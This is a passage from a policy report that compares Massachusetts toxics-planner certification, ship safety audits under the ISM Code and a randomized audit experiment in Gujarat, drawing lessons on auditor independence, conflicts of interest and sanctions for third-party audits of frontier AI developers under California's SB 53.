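The other is that planners may certify plans they wrote themselves. TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Planners* describes general practice planners as authorized to "prepare and certify" plans for any facility, and limited practice planners as authorized to do so for their employer. The regulation requires the planner to examine the plan but does not require someone else to have written it. In the example above, the planner caught a $35,000 omission in other people's work. If she had drafted the analysis herself,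 she might have made the same omission, and nobody would have had a duty to review her figures before she signed.

The two features can occur together, since an environmental manager could write the plan and then certify it as a limited practice planner. The other signer would be a senior official, whom the regulation defines as someone with management responsibility for the people who completed the plan. The planner exercising "independent professional judgment" would therefore be a subordinate of the other signer.

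Descriptions of the planner's role differ accordingly. *Low Hanging Fruit* (Campbell and Levenstein) calls the planner a "third-party policy actor" who monitors facilities' compliance. That description fits an outside consultant better than an employee, and even a consultant certifies only the plan. TURI's *Why Toxics Use Reduction Planning?* (Eliason, 2025) describes a planner as "a champion for your company or client" in finding ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, which makes the planner sound more like an adviser whose work must meet a legal standard.

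There are good reasons for letting advisers sign. An employee may know the production line better than a consultant who visits every two years, and can suggest alternatives before the plant has chosen one. Small plants also don't have to pay for a second expert. If the main obstacle to safer production is that managers haven't noticed profitable changes, independence matters less because the planner and the employer want the same thing.

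The case for this arrangement weakens when a good plan would cost the company money. Nash raises a version of this problem in asking whether Massachusetts could use the act to regulate nanomaterials, engineered particles whose health effects are uncertain. Many of the companies involved develop these materials for sale, so phasing them out would go against their business interest, and Nash warns that the planning "could be an empty exercise". Frontier AI developers are in a similar position because their product is also the hazard, and a stricter capability threshold could delay its sale.

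If California copied the limited practice certificate, a developer's own safety manager could write its framework and certify it. This would make a named person answerable for the quality of the document, which SB 53 does not do, but it would not provide a second opinion. The general practice certificate allows an outsider to certify the framework, although the company still chooses that person.

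### How the state can discipline a planner

MassDEP can suspend, revoke, or refuse to renew a planner's certification for "any good cause". The act names fraud and gross negligence in certifying plans. The regulation adds misrepresentation, unethical conduct, failing to meet the renewal requirements, and violating any provision of the act or the regulation. Since the regulation requires a reasonable effort to obtain data, MassDEP could apparently discipline a planner for a careless review without proving gross negligence. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 contained no comparable power to discipline careless auditors.

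MassDEP can order a planner to complete a remedial course, and can suspend or revoke the certification if the planner fails to complete it. When it revokes a certification, it can also bar the person from reapplying for up to three years. The planner has 21 days to request a hearing, and must then persuade the department that its decision was wrong. MassDEP also keeps any powers it has under other laws.

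Losing the certificate would probably hurt a consultant more than an employee. A consultant could no longer certify plans for any client, but an employee might keep the same job while the company trained a colleague or hired an outside planner. A dispute with the employer could threaten an employee more than one with the state.

The regulation also makes it hard for MassDEP to discover bad work. It has no approval step, so the department does not routinely reject plans. The department receives a summary and a standard certification statement, which would look much the same whether the review was careful or superficial. To tell the difference, an official would have to request the full plan and examine how the planner reached the judgment.

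The official program results that Nash reports measure chemicals and waste, not how often MassDEP reviews plans or how many planners it has disciplined. Without those figures, the disciplinary rules show only what the state can do to a bad planner. A count of sanctions alone would also be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that planners are careful or that MassDEP rarely looks at their work.

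### The environmental management system alternative

Under 2006 amendments to the act, a plant that has completed one plan and two updates can replace every other update of its toxics plan with a resource conservation plan, which might cover its use of energy or water. Or it can stop updating its toxics plan and rely on an environmental management system (EMS), a continuing set of procedures for setting environmental goals, assigning responsibility for them, checking the results and correcting failures.

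MassDEP's *Environmental Management System Planning Guidance* (2016) lists 14 elements the system must contain, including measurable targets, staff training, emergency procedures and management review. The system must treat every listed chemical the plant uses above the threshold as a significant environmental concern. Before a plant can switch, the system must have completed at least one full cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and undergone an independent audit. Further audits must take place at least every two years.

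The plant sends MassDEP a progress report on its targets instead of the plan summary, and explains any shortfall. A TUR planner with suitable training or experience can certify the report, and so can an EMS professional with training or experience in toxics use reduction. A senior manager must also certify that the required elements "are being implemented". The EMS alternative therefore checks conduct as well as documents, and its recurring audit is closer to a compliance audit than anything in the standard planning process.

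The regulation defines an independent auditor as someone qualified by experience or training to audit such systems. The auditor can be an employee of the plant, other than the person responsible for implementing the system. The definition doesn't require a state certificate.

MassDEP's guidance compares how three existing schemes treat independence. Under ISO 14001, an international standard, auditors can demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency program, excluded the facility's direct employees and anyone who had played a substantive role in developing its system. Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme, requires certification by an independent auditor it has accredited. The Massachusetts definition is closest to ISO 14001 and would allow audits by employees whom Performance Track excluded.

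Even this loose definition bars the employee who runs the management system from being its independent auditor, whereas the rules for TUR planners let the employee who writes a toxics plan certify it. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 left "independent" undefined, but its use of "third-party" would probably have ruled out employees. A statute that asked only for an "independent" audit could allow an arrangement like the one in Massachusetts.

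If a plant with an EMS significantly violates environmental rules or its permits, MassDEP can order it to modify the system, audit it or return to writing toxics plans.

### What happened to toxic chemical use

MassDEP tracks a core group of facilities in industries that have stayed subject to the same reporting rules. From 2000 to 2009, after adjustment for changes in production, these facilities cut their use of listed chemicals by 21%, according to Nash. They also cut toxic byproducts by 38%, toxic chemicals shipped in products by 21%, releases on site by 56% and transfers off site by 23%. TURI credits planning with cutting companies' hazardous waste by more than 66% since 1989.

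The reductions are large, but they don't show how much the act contributed. Nash notes that MassDEP had not investigated whether facilities in other states made similar progress. Comparable data on chemical use did not exist elsewhere, although federal data on waste and emissions did. New technology, federal rules or the price of waste disposal could have produced some of the changes even without the plans.

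*Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2010) used an online survey and telephone interviews to study facilities' experience of the program. Nash reports results from a 2008 assessment by the research firm Abt Associates for TURI. Of the managers who took part, 55% thought toxics use reduction projects had increased management's attention to environmental practices, and 51% reported better worker health and safety. The most common difficulty, which 62% mentioned, was finding technically feasible alternatives that worked for both the facility and its clients.

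Managers may be well placed to notice such effects, but these figures record their impressions. The questions were also about projects that plants had carried out, so the answers give little indication of how many plans led to no project. Financial estimates have limits too. In TURI's recent report on competitiveness, Hannahan, Tenney and Hudson (2026) caution that their figures may not capture all the costs and savings of the projects they examined.

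Researchers disagree about how much the act has achieved. O'Rourke and Lee (2004), in *Mandatory planning for environmental innovation*, analyzed how it was implemented and how it motivates companies. They consider it a success and credit a combination of mandatory planning, new forms of accountability and better processes for learning. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed planners and concluded that the planning had brought about only limited change. The two accounts partly agree, because O'Rourke and Lee describe the resulting innovations as incremental. Both are consistent with a law that gets plants to make affordable improvements but seldom leads them to redesign their products.

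### Comparisons between states

The best evidence that planning laws work comes from comparing plants in different states. Fourteen states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tracked just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants subject to a planning law with changes at plants that were not. The plants under planning laws had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals released, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

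This design addresses the main weakness in the Massachusetts results. A nationwide improvement in technology should affect both groups of plants, so it would not by itself produce a difference between them. The comparison is less reliable when the states differ in other ways. States that adopted planning laws may also have enforced other environmental rules more strictly, and a study of this kind has to separate the effects of such differences from the effect of the planning law.

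In *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, Ramirez Harrington found a similar pattern among facilities belonging to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1991 to 2001. Facilities adopted more pollution prevention measures in states that required reporting and planning. Because the sample came from large companies, the result is some evidence that planning duties affect more than small plants with little expertise of their own.

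Studies like these rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of releases that plants report themselves. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, programs that help regulators monitor pollution can either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure a planner's work. A planner who compared purchase records with the flow diagram and found 3,000 pounds of unrecorded solvent would have done the job well, but the plant's reported pollution would go up.

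None of these studies, as their authors describe them, isolates the effect of the planner's signature. Massachusetts combined certification with a duty to plan, annual reporting, fees, and technical assistance partly funded by those fees. Every standard plan in the state needs a planner's certification, so there is no group of uncertified plans to compare them with. Bennear's results concern planning laws as a class, and the improvement could have occurred because plants had to study their processes, regardless of who signed the plan.

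Researchers could test the effect of the signature more directly by comparing states that require a certified planner with states that require only a plan. In Massachusetts, they could check the plans that plants keep on site to see whether outside planners identify more options, or correct more errors, than employees who certify their own work. Without such studies, the evidence for requiring companies to plan is considerably stronger than that for requiring a certified person to sign the plan. California already requires large frontier developers to write a framework, so the Massachusetts results offer little guidance on how much a certifier would add.

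## Ship safety audits by organizations acting for the flag state

Shipping provides a closer model for a compliance audit than the Massachusetts toxics law does. The International Safety Management Code (ISM Code) requires a shipping company to write its own safety management system and follow it, and auditors visit the company's offices and ships to check that it does. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in 1993 and made it mandatory from July 1998.

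Much of the evidence on how the Code works comes from IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024). IMO's secretariat commissioned it from a panel of four maritime safety experts, whose conclusions are their own. They used audit results, port inspection records, accident reports, a survey of seafarers, and 30 interviews with governments, shipping companies, seafarers' organizations and others in the industry.

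### Why shipping adopted the Code

International safety rules for ships once focused on structure, machinery and equipment. In the late 1980s, accident investigators were finding major management errors. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Later that year, IMO's assembly called for guidelines on how companies should manage ferries of this type. IMO then developed guidelines for ships in general, which became the Code.

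According to its preamble, the Code consists of broad principles because no two shipping companies are the same and ships operate under very different conditions. Coglianese and Lazer give much the same reason for choosing management-based regulation.

### What a company has to write

Under IMO's Code, a company's safety management system must include:

1. a safety and environmental protection policy;
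2. instructions and procedures for operating ships safely and lawfully;
3. defined levels of authority and lines of communication among staff on shore and on board;
4. procedures for reporting accidents and breaches of the Code;
5. procedures for preparing for and responding to emergencies;
6. procedures for internal audits and management reviews.

The company must also assess all the risks it has identified and establish safeguards against them. It must identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous and take steps to make that equipment more reliable. It must name a "designated person" on shore who monitors safety and has direct access to top management. The ship's master must have overriding authority over safety decisions. The company audits itself at least once a year, using staff who are independent of the area they audit unless the company is too small for that.

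A frontier AI framework and the ISM Code both cover topics such as assessing risks, responding to incidents and assigning responsibility inside the company. In both cases the company also decides how much protection is enough, and the ISM Code doesn't specify how a company should assess a risk.

Several companies told IMO's panel that this freedom encourages them to take ownership of their safety systems, and one warned against adding prescriptive rules. An interviewee from a recognized organization called the Code a "double-edged sword" because good companies use it to build a useful tool, while poor ones exploit how little it specifies.

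The same vagueness limits how well an auditor can judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. International guidance discourages flag states from adding detailed criteria, because companies might then adopt solutions prepared by others that don't suit their operations. An auditor can therefore check that a company has assessed its risks and uses the safeguards it chose, but has little basis for requiring stronger ones.

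### From the flag state to the individual auditor

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is legally responsible for verifying that the ship and its company comply. Some flag states do all the auditing themselves, but most delegate it to recognized organizations, usually classification societies. Classification societies are private bodies that write technical standards for ships and survey ships against them.

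Large registries have a practical reason to delegate. One flag state official told IMO's panel that a government office could never keep up with the daily audits and inspections of its whole fleet, but recognized organizations have staff around the world.

The flag state authorizes an organization, which supplies the auditors. There is no separate profession of licensed ship safety auditors comparable to TUR planners in Massachusetts. Under an appendix to the international guidelines for flag states, auditors from both governments and recognized organizations should have training in auditing and either a technical education or a nautical qualification with experience as a ship's officer. Even so, most of the groups the panel interviewed complained of inconsistency between auditors, and some blamed poor training.

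This arrangement also determines whom the state can discipline. The flag states in the study said they could suspend a recognized organization that performed badly. They have no personal certificate to revoke if one auditor does careless work, so they depend on the organization to retrain or remove that person. Flag states may also be reluctant to suspend a large organization, because many ships would then need another organization to audit them.

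Flag states supervise these organizations in several ways. Some authorize only members of the International Association of Classification Societies. Flag states may also issue written instructions, audit the organizations periodically, observe their audits of ships and companies, or look for trends in their results. But one recognized organization told the panel that this supervision varied "from annual visits to nothing at all".

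### The two certificates

A ship needs two certificates under IMO's Code, one for the company that operates it and one for the ship.

| | Document of Compliance | Safety Management Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The company | The ship |
| What it is evidence of | The company is capable of complying with the Code | The ship is complying with the Code |
| Maximum validity | Five years | Five years |
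| Audits during that period | Every year, within three months of the anniversary date | At least one, between the second and third anniversaries if there is only one |
| Scope | Only the types of ship that it names | One ship |
| Reasons for withdrawal | No request for the annual audit, or evidence of a major non-conformity | No request for the intermediate audit, evidence of a major non-conformity, or withdrawal of the company's document |

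New companies and newly acquired ships have no record for an auditor to examine, so they can obtain interim documents. A new company can get an interim Document of Compliance for up to 12 months if it has a suitable system and plans to implement it fully. A ship that is new, or has changed its flag or operator, can get an interim certificate for up to six months, which may be extended. An AI developer that had just adopted its first framework would be similarly hard to audit, because the auditor could read the framework but would have little conduct to compare with it.

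Suppose a company's system requires the crew to start the emergency generator every week and record the result. An auditor on board could read the records, question the engineer and watch a test. If the crew had missed two tests, the auditor would probably record a non-conformity, meaning that objective evidence shows the ship has not met a specified requirement. If the generator had not worked for months and the engineer had invented the records, the auditor could call it a major non-conformity. Under the Code, that term covers a deviation that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction. It also covers a lack of "effective and systematic implementation" of a Code requirement.

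The Code directs the flag state to withdraw a certificate if there is evidence of a major non-conformity. In practice, an auditor can downgrade the finding once the company has taken immediate corrective action, so the ship does not automatically lose its certificate. But if a company loses its Document of Compliance, all its ships lose their Safety Management Certificates too, so a failure in the office can stop a fleet. SB 53 has no comparable sanction, because a developer's right to release a model does not depend on a certificate.

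### Port inspections as a second check

When a ship is in a foreign port, that country's government can inspect it under port state control, which IMO's panel calls the "last line of defence". Inspectors check certificates, crew documents and the ship's condition, and may ask the crew to demonstrate equipment or a drill. They can record a deficiency or, if the problem is serious enough, detain the ship. Most regional inspection schemes use a targeting system to choose which ships to inspect.

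In the generator example, a port inspector could ask the crew to start the machine. If it failed, the inspector might record only the broken generator, or might also conclude that the company's maintenance procedures had failed and record a deficiency under the ISM Code. Inspectors don't always judge such cases the same way. One shipping company told the panel that inspectors increasingly treated ordinary defects as failures of safety management.

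Port inspectors see much less than auditors should. A visit may last only a few hours because the ship is about to sail, and one inspector told the panel that inspectors often look at records without verifying that the crew did the work. Management fixes are also harder to confirm than mechanical repairs. An inspector can return and watch a repaired generator start, but has to rely largely on documents to judge whether the company now manages maintenance properly.

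Even when port inspections aren't thorough, they have the advantage that neither the shipowner nor the flag state chooses the inspector. But some interviewees reported inconsistent standards between countries, and one group mentioned bribery.

The inspection schemes also use their results to check the auditors. The Paris scheme, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, and the Tokyo scheme, which covers the Asia-Pacific, publish tables that rank recognized organizations by how often port inspectors detain ships for faults the organization should have prevented. Inspectors are more likely to target ships certified by a poorly ranked organization, which gives shipowners a reason to avoid lax ones. The tables also let the public compare auditors without reading confidential audit reports. But they reflect what inspectors can find in port, so they are less likely to expose an auditor who overlooks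 poor management on a ship in good physical condition.

Frontier AI has no close equivalent to port inspections. A government institute could test a released model and find that a promised safeguard didn't work, and over time such findings might show whose audits were unreliable. The institute would have more trouble checking internal promises, such as how the developer uses an unreleased model, because there is no point at which the developer has to make that model available for inspection.

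### Accidents since the Code

Thirty years ago, the world fleet lost about 200 ships of more than 100 gross tons a year, according to IMO's panel. In 2023 it lost 26, the lowest number on record. But reported serious casualties, such as collisions, fires and machinery failures, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. Data from InterManager, an association of ship managers, showed no noticeable decrease over ten years in deaths and accidents involving falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats.

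Neither trend shows what the Code achieved. Better navigation equipment, stronger ships and more port inspections could all have reduced losses, and no comparable international fleet operated without the Code. The panel did not adjust the casualty figures for fleet size, and better reporting could make them rise even if ships were no more dangerous. The two measures also cover different events, because a ship can have a serious engine failure without sinking.

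The panel acknowledges that most studies of the Code have been inconclusive about its specific benefits. One survey of 163 shipping companies in Greece found that those certified to ISO quality management standards put the Code into practice more effectively. The standards may help, but companies that volunteer for an extra standard may have been better run to begin with.

The interviews provide some evidence of how the Code could have helped. Most groups said it had raised safety standards and made companies more accountable for what happened on their ships. One recognized organization said the main benefit was that someone finally audited the managers, who influence safety more than anyone else. These are the impressions of people who work with the Code, many of whom have an interest in its success, but they describe the benefit its drafters intended.

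### What auditors and port inspectors found

The audit records in IMO's study cover 2019 to 2023. Five recognized organizations, which the panel did not name, reported how often their ship audits found a non-conformity.

| Recognized organization | Ship audits | Share with at least one non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| B | 7,715 | 45.8% |
| C | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| D | 8,090 | 20.3% |
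| F | 21,696 | 24.2% |

Organization B found problems about five times as often as organization A. The gap was similar in company audits, where organization B found non-conformities in 50.1% of audits and organization A in 9.1%.

B may be stricter, it may have had worse clients, or the organizations may have classified the same problems differently. The panel excluded "observations", a milder kind of finding, so an auditor who recorded small problems as observations would appear to have found fewer faults. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare audits of similar ships or have two organizations audit the same ship.

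Major non-conformities were uncommon. Five organizations recorded 25,166 non-conformities on ships, of which 1,499 (about 6%) were major, and 5,652 in company audits, of which 150 (under 3%) were major. One flag state official told the panel that he or she had yet to see a recognized organization record a major non-conformity. The figures show that these organizations do record them, but not whether auditors downplay serious problems or seldom encounter them.

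Port inspection records from the Tokyo scheme, to which 22 authorities belong, seem to show a large improvement in safety management.

| Tokyo scheme | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 31,018 | 30,887 |
| Inspections that found an ISM deficiency | 2,329 | 1,190 |
| ISM deficiencies recorded | 3,100 | 1,190 |
| All detentions | 1,395 | 1,334 |
| Detentions with an ISM deficiency | 577 | 447 |

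Inspectors found ISM deficiencies on about half as many inspections in 2023 as in 2013, although the total number of inspections was almost the same. However, they may have changed how they recorded deficiencies. In 2013 they recorded an average of 1.3 ISM deficiencies for each inspection that found any, while in 2023 the average was exactly one. The total number of detentions hardly changed, and detentions with an ISM deficiency fell by only 23%. The detention rate for ships with an ISM deficiency rose from 24.8% to 37.6%. Inspectors may have begun to reserve the ISM label for more serious cases, which would reduce the count even if companies managed their ships no better.

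#### Comparing the two sets of findings

Auditors and port inspectors tended to find the same types of problem. Maintenance was the largest category for both, accounting for 31.6% of non-conformities in ship audits and 22.9% of ISM deficiencies in Tokyo inspections from 2013 to 2023. Both groups also often found problems with shipboard operations and emergency preparedness.

The frequency of findings is harder to compare. From 2019 to 2023, port inspectors recorded an ISM deficiency in about 4% of inspections, well below the rate at which even organization A's auditors found non-conformities. But the auditors were specifically examining the safety management system, while port inspectors had many other things to check and could record a problem as a physical defect instead, so the gap doesn't show that the auditors were stricter.

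A more useful comparison would measure how often inspectors detained a ship soon after it passed an audit. The panel generally could not do this, because most of the audit data lacked the identification numbers needed to link it to other records. An AI audit law could easily avoid this problem by requiring auditors to identify the developer, the model and the version of the framework in a standard form, even if the state kept those records confidential.

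#### What the accident reports add

The panel also analyzed 65 accident investigation reports. In 53 of them, problems with the safety management system had contributed to the accident. In 26 cases the crew had not followed written procedures, and in 22 risk assessment or analysis was lacking. Two experienced analysts judged that someone could have identified the weakness before the accident in 50 cases, although in 13 of these they answered only "maybe" or "probably".

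This is some of the strongest evidence that the checks miss serious problems, but it doesn't show how often they do. The panel found nearly all the reports by searching a database for accidents from 2010 onward whose entries mentioned safety management, so a high share of management failures was to be expected. The analysts knew that an accident had happened, which can make earlier warning signs look more obvious than they were. Their question also covered inspections of any kind, so port inspectors or the flag state, rather than the auditor, may have missed some of the opportunities.

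### Ships that were in order on paper

Paperwork was the most consistent complaint that IMO's panel heard. Every group it interviewed said that safety management systems had increased it. Of the 273 seafarers who named an area of the Code that needed improvement, 27.5% said there was too much paperwork. One described a 29-page form for familiarizing new crew members with a ship. This percentage does not represent seafarers in general, because the question asked for problems and most of the survey's 1,501 respondents did not answer it. However, earlier interview studies reported similar complaints.

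Some of that research helps explain how a company can have impressive documents and a poorly run ship. Bhattacharya, whose work the panel reviews, studied two tanker companies where managers considered the safety systems robust, but seafarers said the procedures were generic and their own experience kept them safe. In two and a half years of fieldwork on eight ships, Vandeskog found that many seafarers saw the system as imposed on them. A crew that thinks a checklist is irrelevant to its work may fill it in without doing what it describes.

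Audits can make this worse. Batalden and Sydnes interviewed 18 people who worked in one part of the industry, supply ships for offshore platforms. They found that auditors assessed compliance mainly by inspecting documents, and that some companies adapted their systems to suit the audit instead of making them effective. Audits also took place in port, so auditors could not see how the crew worked at sea. These findings may not apply equally to other parts of the industry.

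Records of hours of rest are the clearest example of records that can't be trusted. In one port inspection campaign, at least 90% of ships appeared to comply with the rules on work and rest. A global survey of 4,860 seafarers put compliance at 11.7% to 16.1%. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and tired seafarers may be more likely to answer such a survey. But the gap is very large, and other studies have found that crews falsify their records, so an inspector who compares those records with the rules will find nothing wrong.

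The panel describes one accident in which the safety management system was in good order in theory, but the crew didn't use it. In another, documents on firefighting and emergencies contained wrong or incomplete information, and the crew had trouble keeping up with maintenance. An auditor would have had to watch the crew at work or question them closely to find the problem in the first case, while a careful reading of the documents might have revealed the problem in the second.

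One way auditors can do this is to watch an emergency drill, because a crew can't demonstrate procedures that it has only recorded on paper. The Code requires companies to hold drills, but not all flag states require auditors to watch one. The panel recommended that auditors observe drills. After hearing complaints that remote audits had continued beyond the COVID-19 pandemic, it also recommended that auditors carry out ship audits on board unless circumstances are exceptional.

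An auditor of a frontier AI developer could apply the same idea. As well as reading the procedure for stopping a dangerous model, the auditor could ask staff to demonstrate it on a test system at short notice. This would show whether staff knew the procedure and whether the controls worked, but not whether managers would stop a profitable model.

Oil companies no longer rely on the certificates alone. They developed their own standards for the tankers they charter, partly because they lacked confidence in certification under the Code. One shipping company told the panel that its ships and offices had passed flag state audits with no findings, and that port inspectors or an oil company then reported 20 problems within weeks. That is one company's account, and the later visitors may have applied different standards. The oil companies' decision to have ships examined a second time is firmer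 evidence, because they had to pay for it.

### Auditors whom the shipowner chooses and pays

A recognized organization acts for the flag state, but the shipowner usually chooses it and pays its fees. It may also be the ship's classification society, which earns further fees from the same owner for surveying the hull and machinery. An auditor who records a serious failure could therefore put the organization's survey fees at risk as well as its audit fee.

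Nearly all the groups that IMO's panel interviewed agreed that this creates a risk of a conflict of interest, and felt that commercial pressure had reduced the quality of audits. A shipping company said that auditors "almost don't want to tell us that we are not complying", for fear that it would take its business elsewhere. A port inspector described another conflict, in which a classification society audits a system that it might have helped the company develop. Massachusetts similarly lets planners certify plans that they wrote themselves.

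Commercial pressure can also affect an audit without anyone deciding to be lenient. Interviewees said that auditors spent too little time on board, combined several audits in one visit, and accepted weak evidence that a company had corrected a problem. Shorter audits cost the owner less and let the organization do more of them. Recognized organizations themselves asked for a minimum audit length so that competitors could not win business by offering quicker audits.

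Flag states, which are supposed to correct the auditors' incentives, have similar incentives themselves. They compete for registrations, and owners who dislike one country's demands can register their ships in another. Interviewees described "flag shopping" for the country that would accept the smallest crew. A flag state that supervised its recognized organizations strictly could therefore lose ships.

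This evidence consists mostly of what people in the industry believe. A few groups said they had not experienced a conflict of interest. The flag states reported that their ships' performance had deteriorated after they delegated certification, but the study gives no before-and-after figures. Owners' freedom to choose an auditor may also have contributed to the gap between organizations A and B, if owners of badly run ships seek out lenient organizations, but the data can't confirm this. Experiments in other industries have tested more directly how auditors are affected when the companies they audit pay them.

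The panel favoured having one organization audit a ship's safety management and another carry out its other official surveys. It acknowledged that a single organization would know the ship better, but thought reducing conflicts of interest mattered more. Separation would limit how much business an auditor could lose by reporting a failure, and no organization would have to criticize a ship it had approved in another role. But the owner could still choose and pay both organizations.

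A similar rule for AI would bar a firm from auditing a developer's framework if it also sold that developer security consulting or model evaluations. The rule would be harder to apply in a small market, where few firms have the expertise and many may already work for the developers.

### The *Erika* case

People harmed by a negligent audit may be able to hold the auditor responsible even if the flag state does nothing. The best-known example involves the *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. RINA, an Italian classification society, had surveyed the ship and issued its certificates.

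A Paris court convicted RINA of a pollution offence in 2008, along with the oil company Total and the people who owned and managed the ship. The court found that RINA had carelessly renewed the ship's classification certificate despite signs of corrosion. France's Court of Cassation upheld the conviction in 2012. The fine was €375,000, but the courts also made the defendants jointly liable for around €200 million in damages.

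RINA argued that French courts had no jurisdiction over it, because it had certified the ship on behalf of Malta and shared that country's immunity. The argument failed on the ground that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. The outcome left some doubt about whether a recognized organization could escape liability for its work for a flag state if it objected at the right time.

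The case concerned the physical condition of a ship, so it doesn't establish how a court would treat a poor audit of a safety management system. Causation would probably be harder to prove for such an audit, because corrosion can directly weaken a hull, while a missed drill that an auditor overlooks may contribute to an accident only if the crew later responds badly to an emergency.

Claimants against an AI auditor would face the same difficulty. They would have to show that a competent audit would have uncovered the developer's breach, and that correcting it would have prevented the harm. A law could clarify their position by specifying what standard of care an auditor owes and to whom, and whether an auditor acting for the state shares its immunity. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 specified none of these.

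## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor isn't employed by the company under review, which removes one conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists this as a possible advantage over purely internal review. But another conflict arises if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as shipowners usually do. Economists working in India measured this problem and tested a way to reduce it.

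### How leniency wins business

If an auditor reports that a client has broken its own safety plan, the client may hire someone else the next year. Other companies learn which auditors report breaches, so an auditor who wants work has a reason to become known for leniency. Lenient auditors can also charge less, because they can skip much of the work if they already know what the report will conclude. Careful auditors then lose clients to cheaper and more agreeable rivals, unless those rivals face consequences for false reports.

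A simple inequality describes the auditor's position. Let *F* be the future income the auditor expects from the client, and *q* the added chance of losing it after an honest report. Let *S* be the money the auditor saves by skipping work, *p* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* what the auditor then loses in fines, licenses and other business. A false report pays if

*qF* + *S* > *pL*.

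Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future fees, an honest report adds a 50% chance of losing them, and skipping work saves $200,000. The expected gain from skipping the work and reporting falsely is then $2.7 million. If false reports have a 10% chance of discovery, honesty is more profitable only if the auditor would lose more than $27 million when caught, which is far above the $10,000 maximum penalty in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

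Many auditors would report honestly even if it lost them money, and few would do this calculation. But Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can unconsciously bias auditors toward results their clients like. Auditors can also have much more than audit fees at stake. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

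AI developers also decide who may test their unreleased models, so an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this risk may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The auditor sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

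*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the rules already contained. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

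Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. They could lose their certificates for this, but the regulator reviewed most reports only as a formality, so they were unlikely to be caught.

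#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. In 2009 and 2010 the treatment plants had a different kind of audit:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
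- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat measurements, called backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

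Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

#### Reported and measured pollution

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings also fell just below the limit.

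| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The percentages in the last row are the gap between how often auditors and backcheckers reported compliance. The second percentage is calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimate that the new system reduced the gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting therefore continued.

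Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the treatment group than at plants that had hired them directly. This is good evidence that the new system changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest firms.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of a reduction in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

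However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, some of which became much cleaner but still broke the law. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave plants the most reason to cut pollution when an accurate report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those where it exceeded ten times the limit.

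If an AI developer expects no penalty for a breach, better auditing might make reports more accurate without making the developer more careful.

#### Which parts of the reform made the difference

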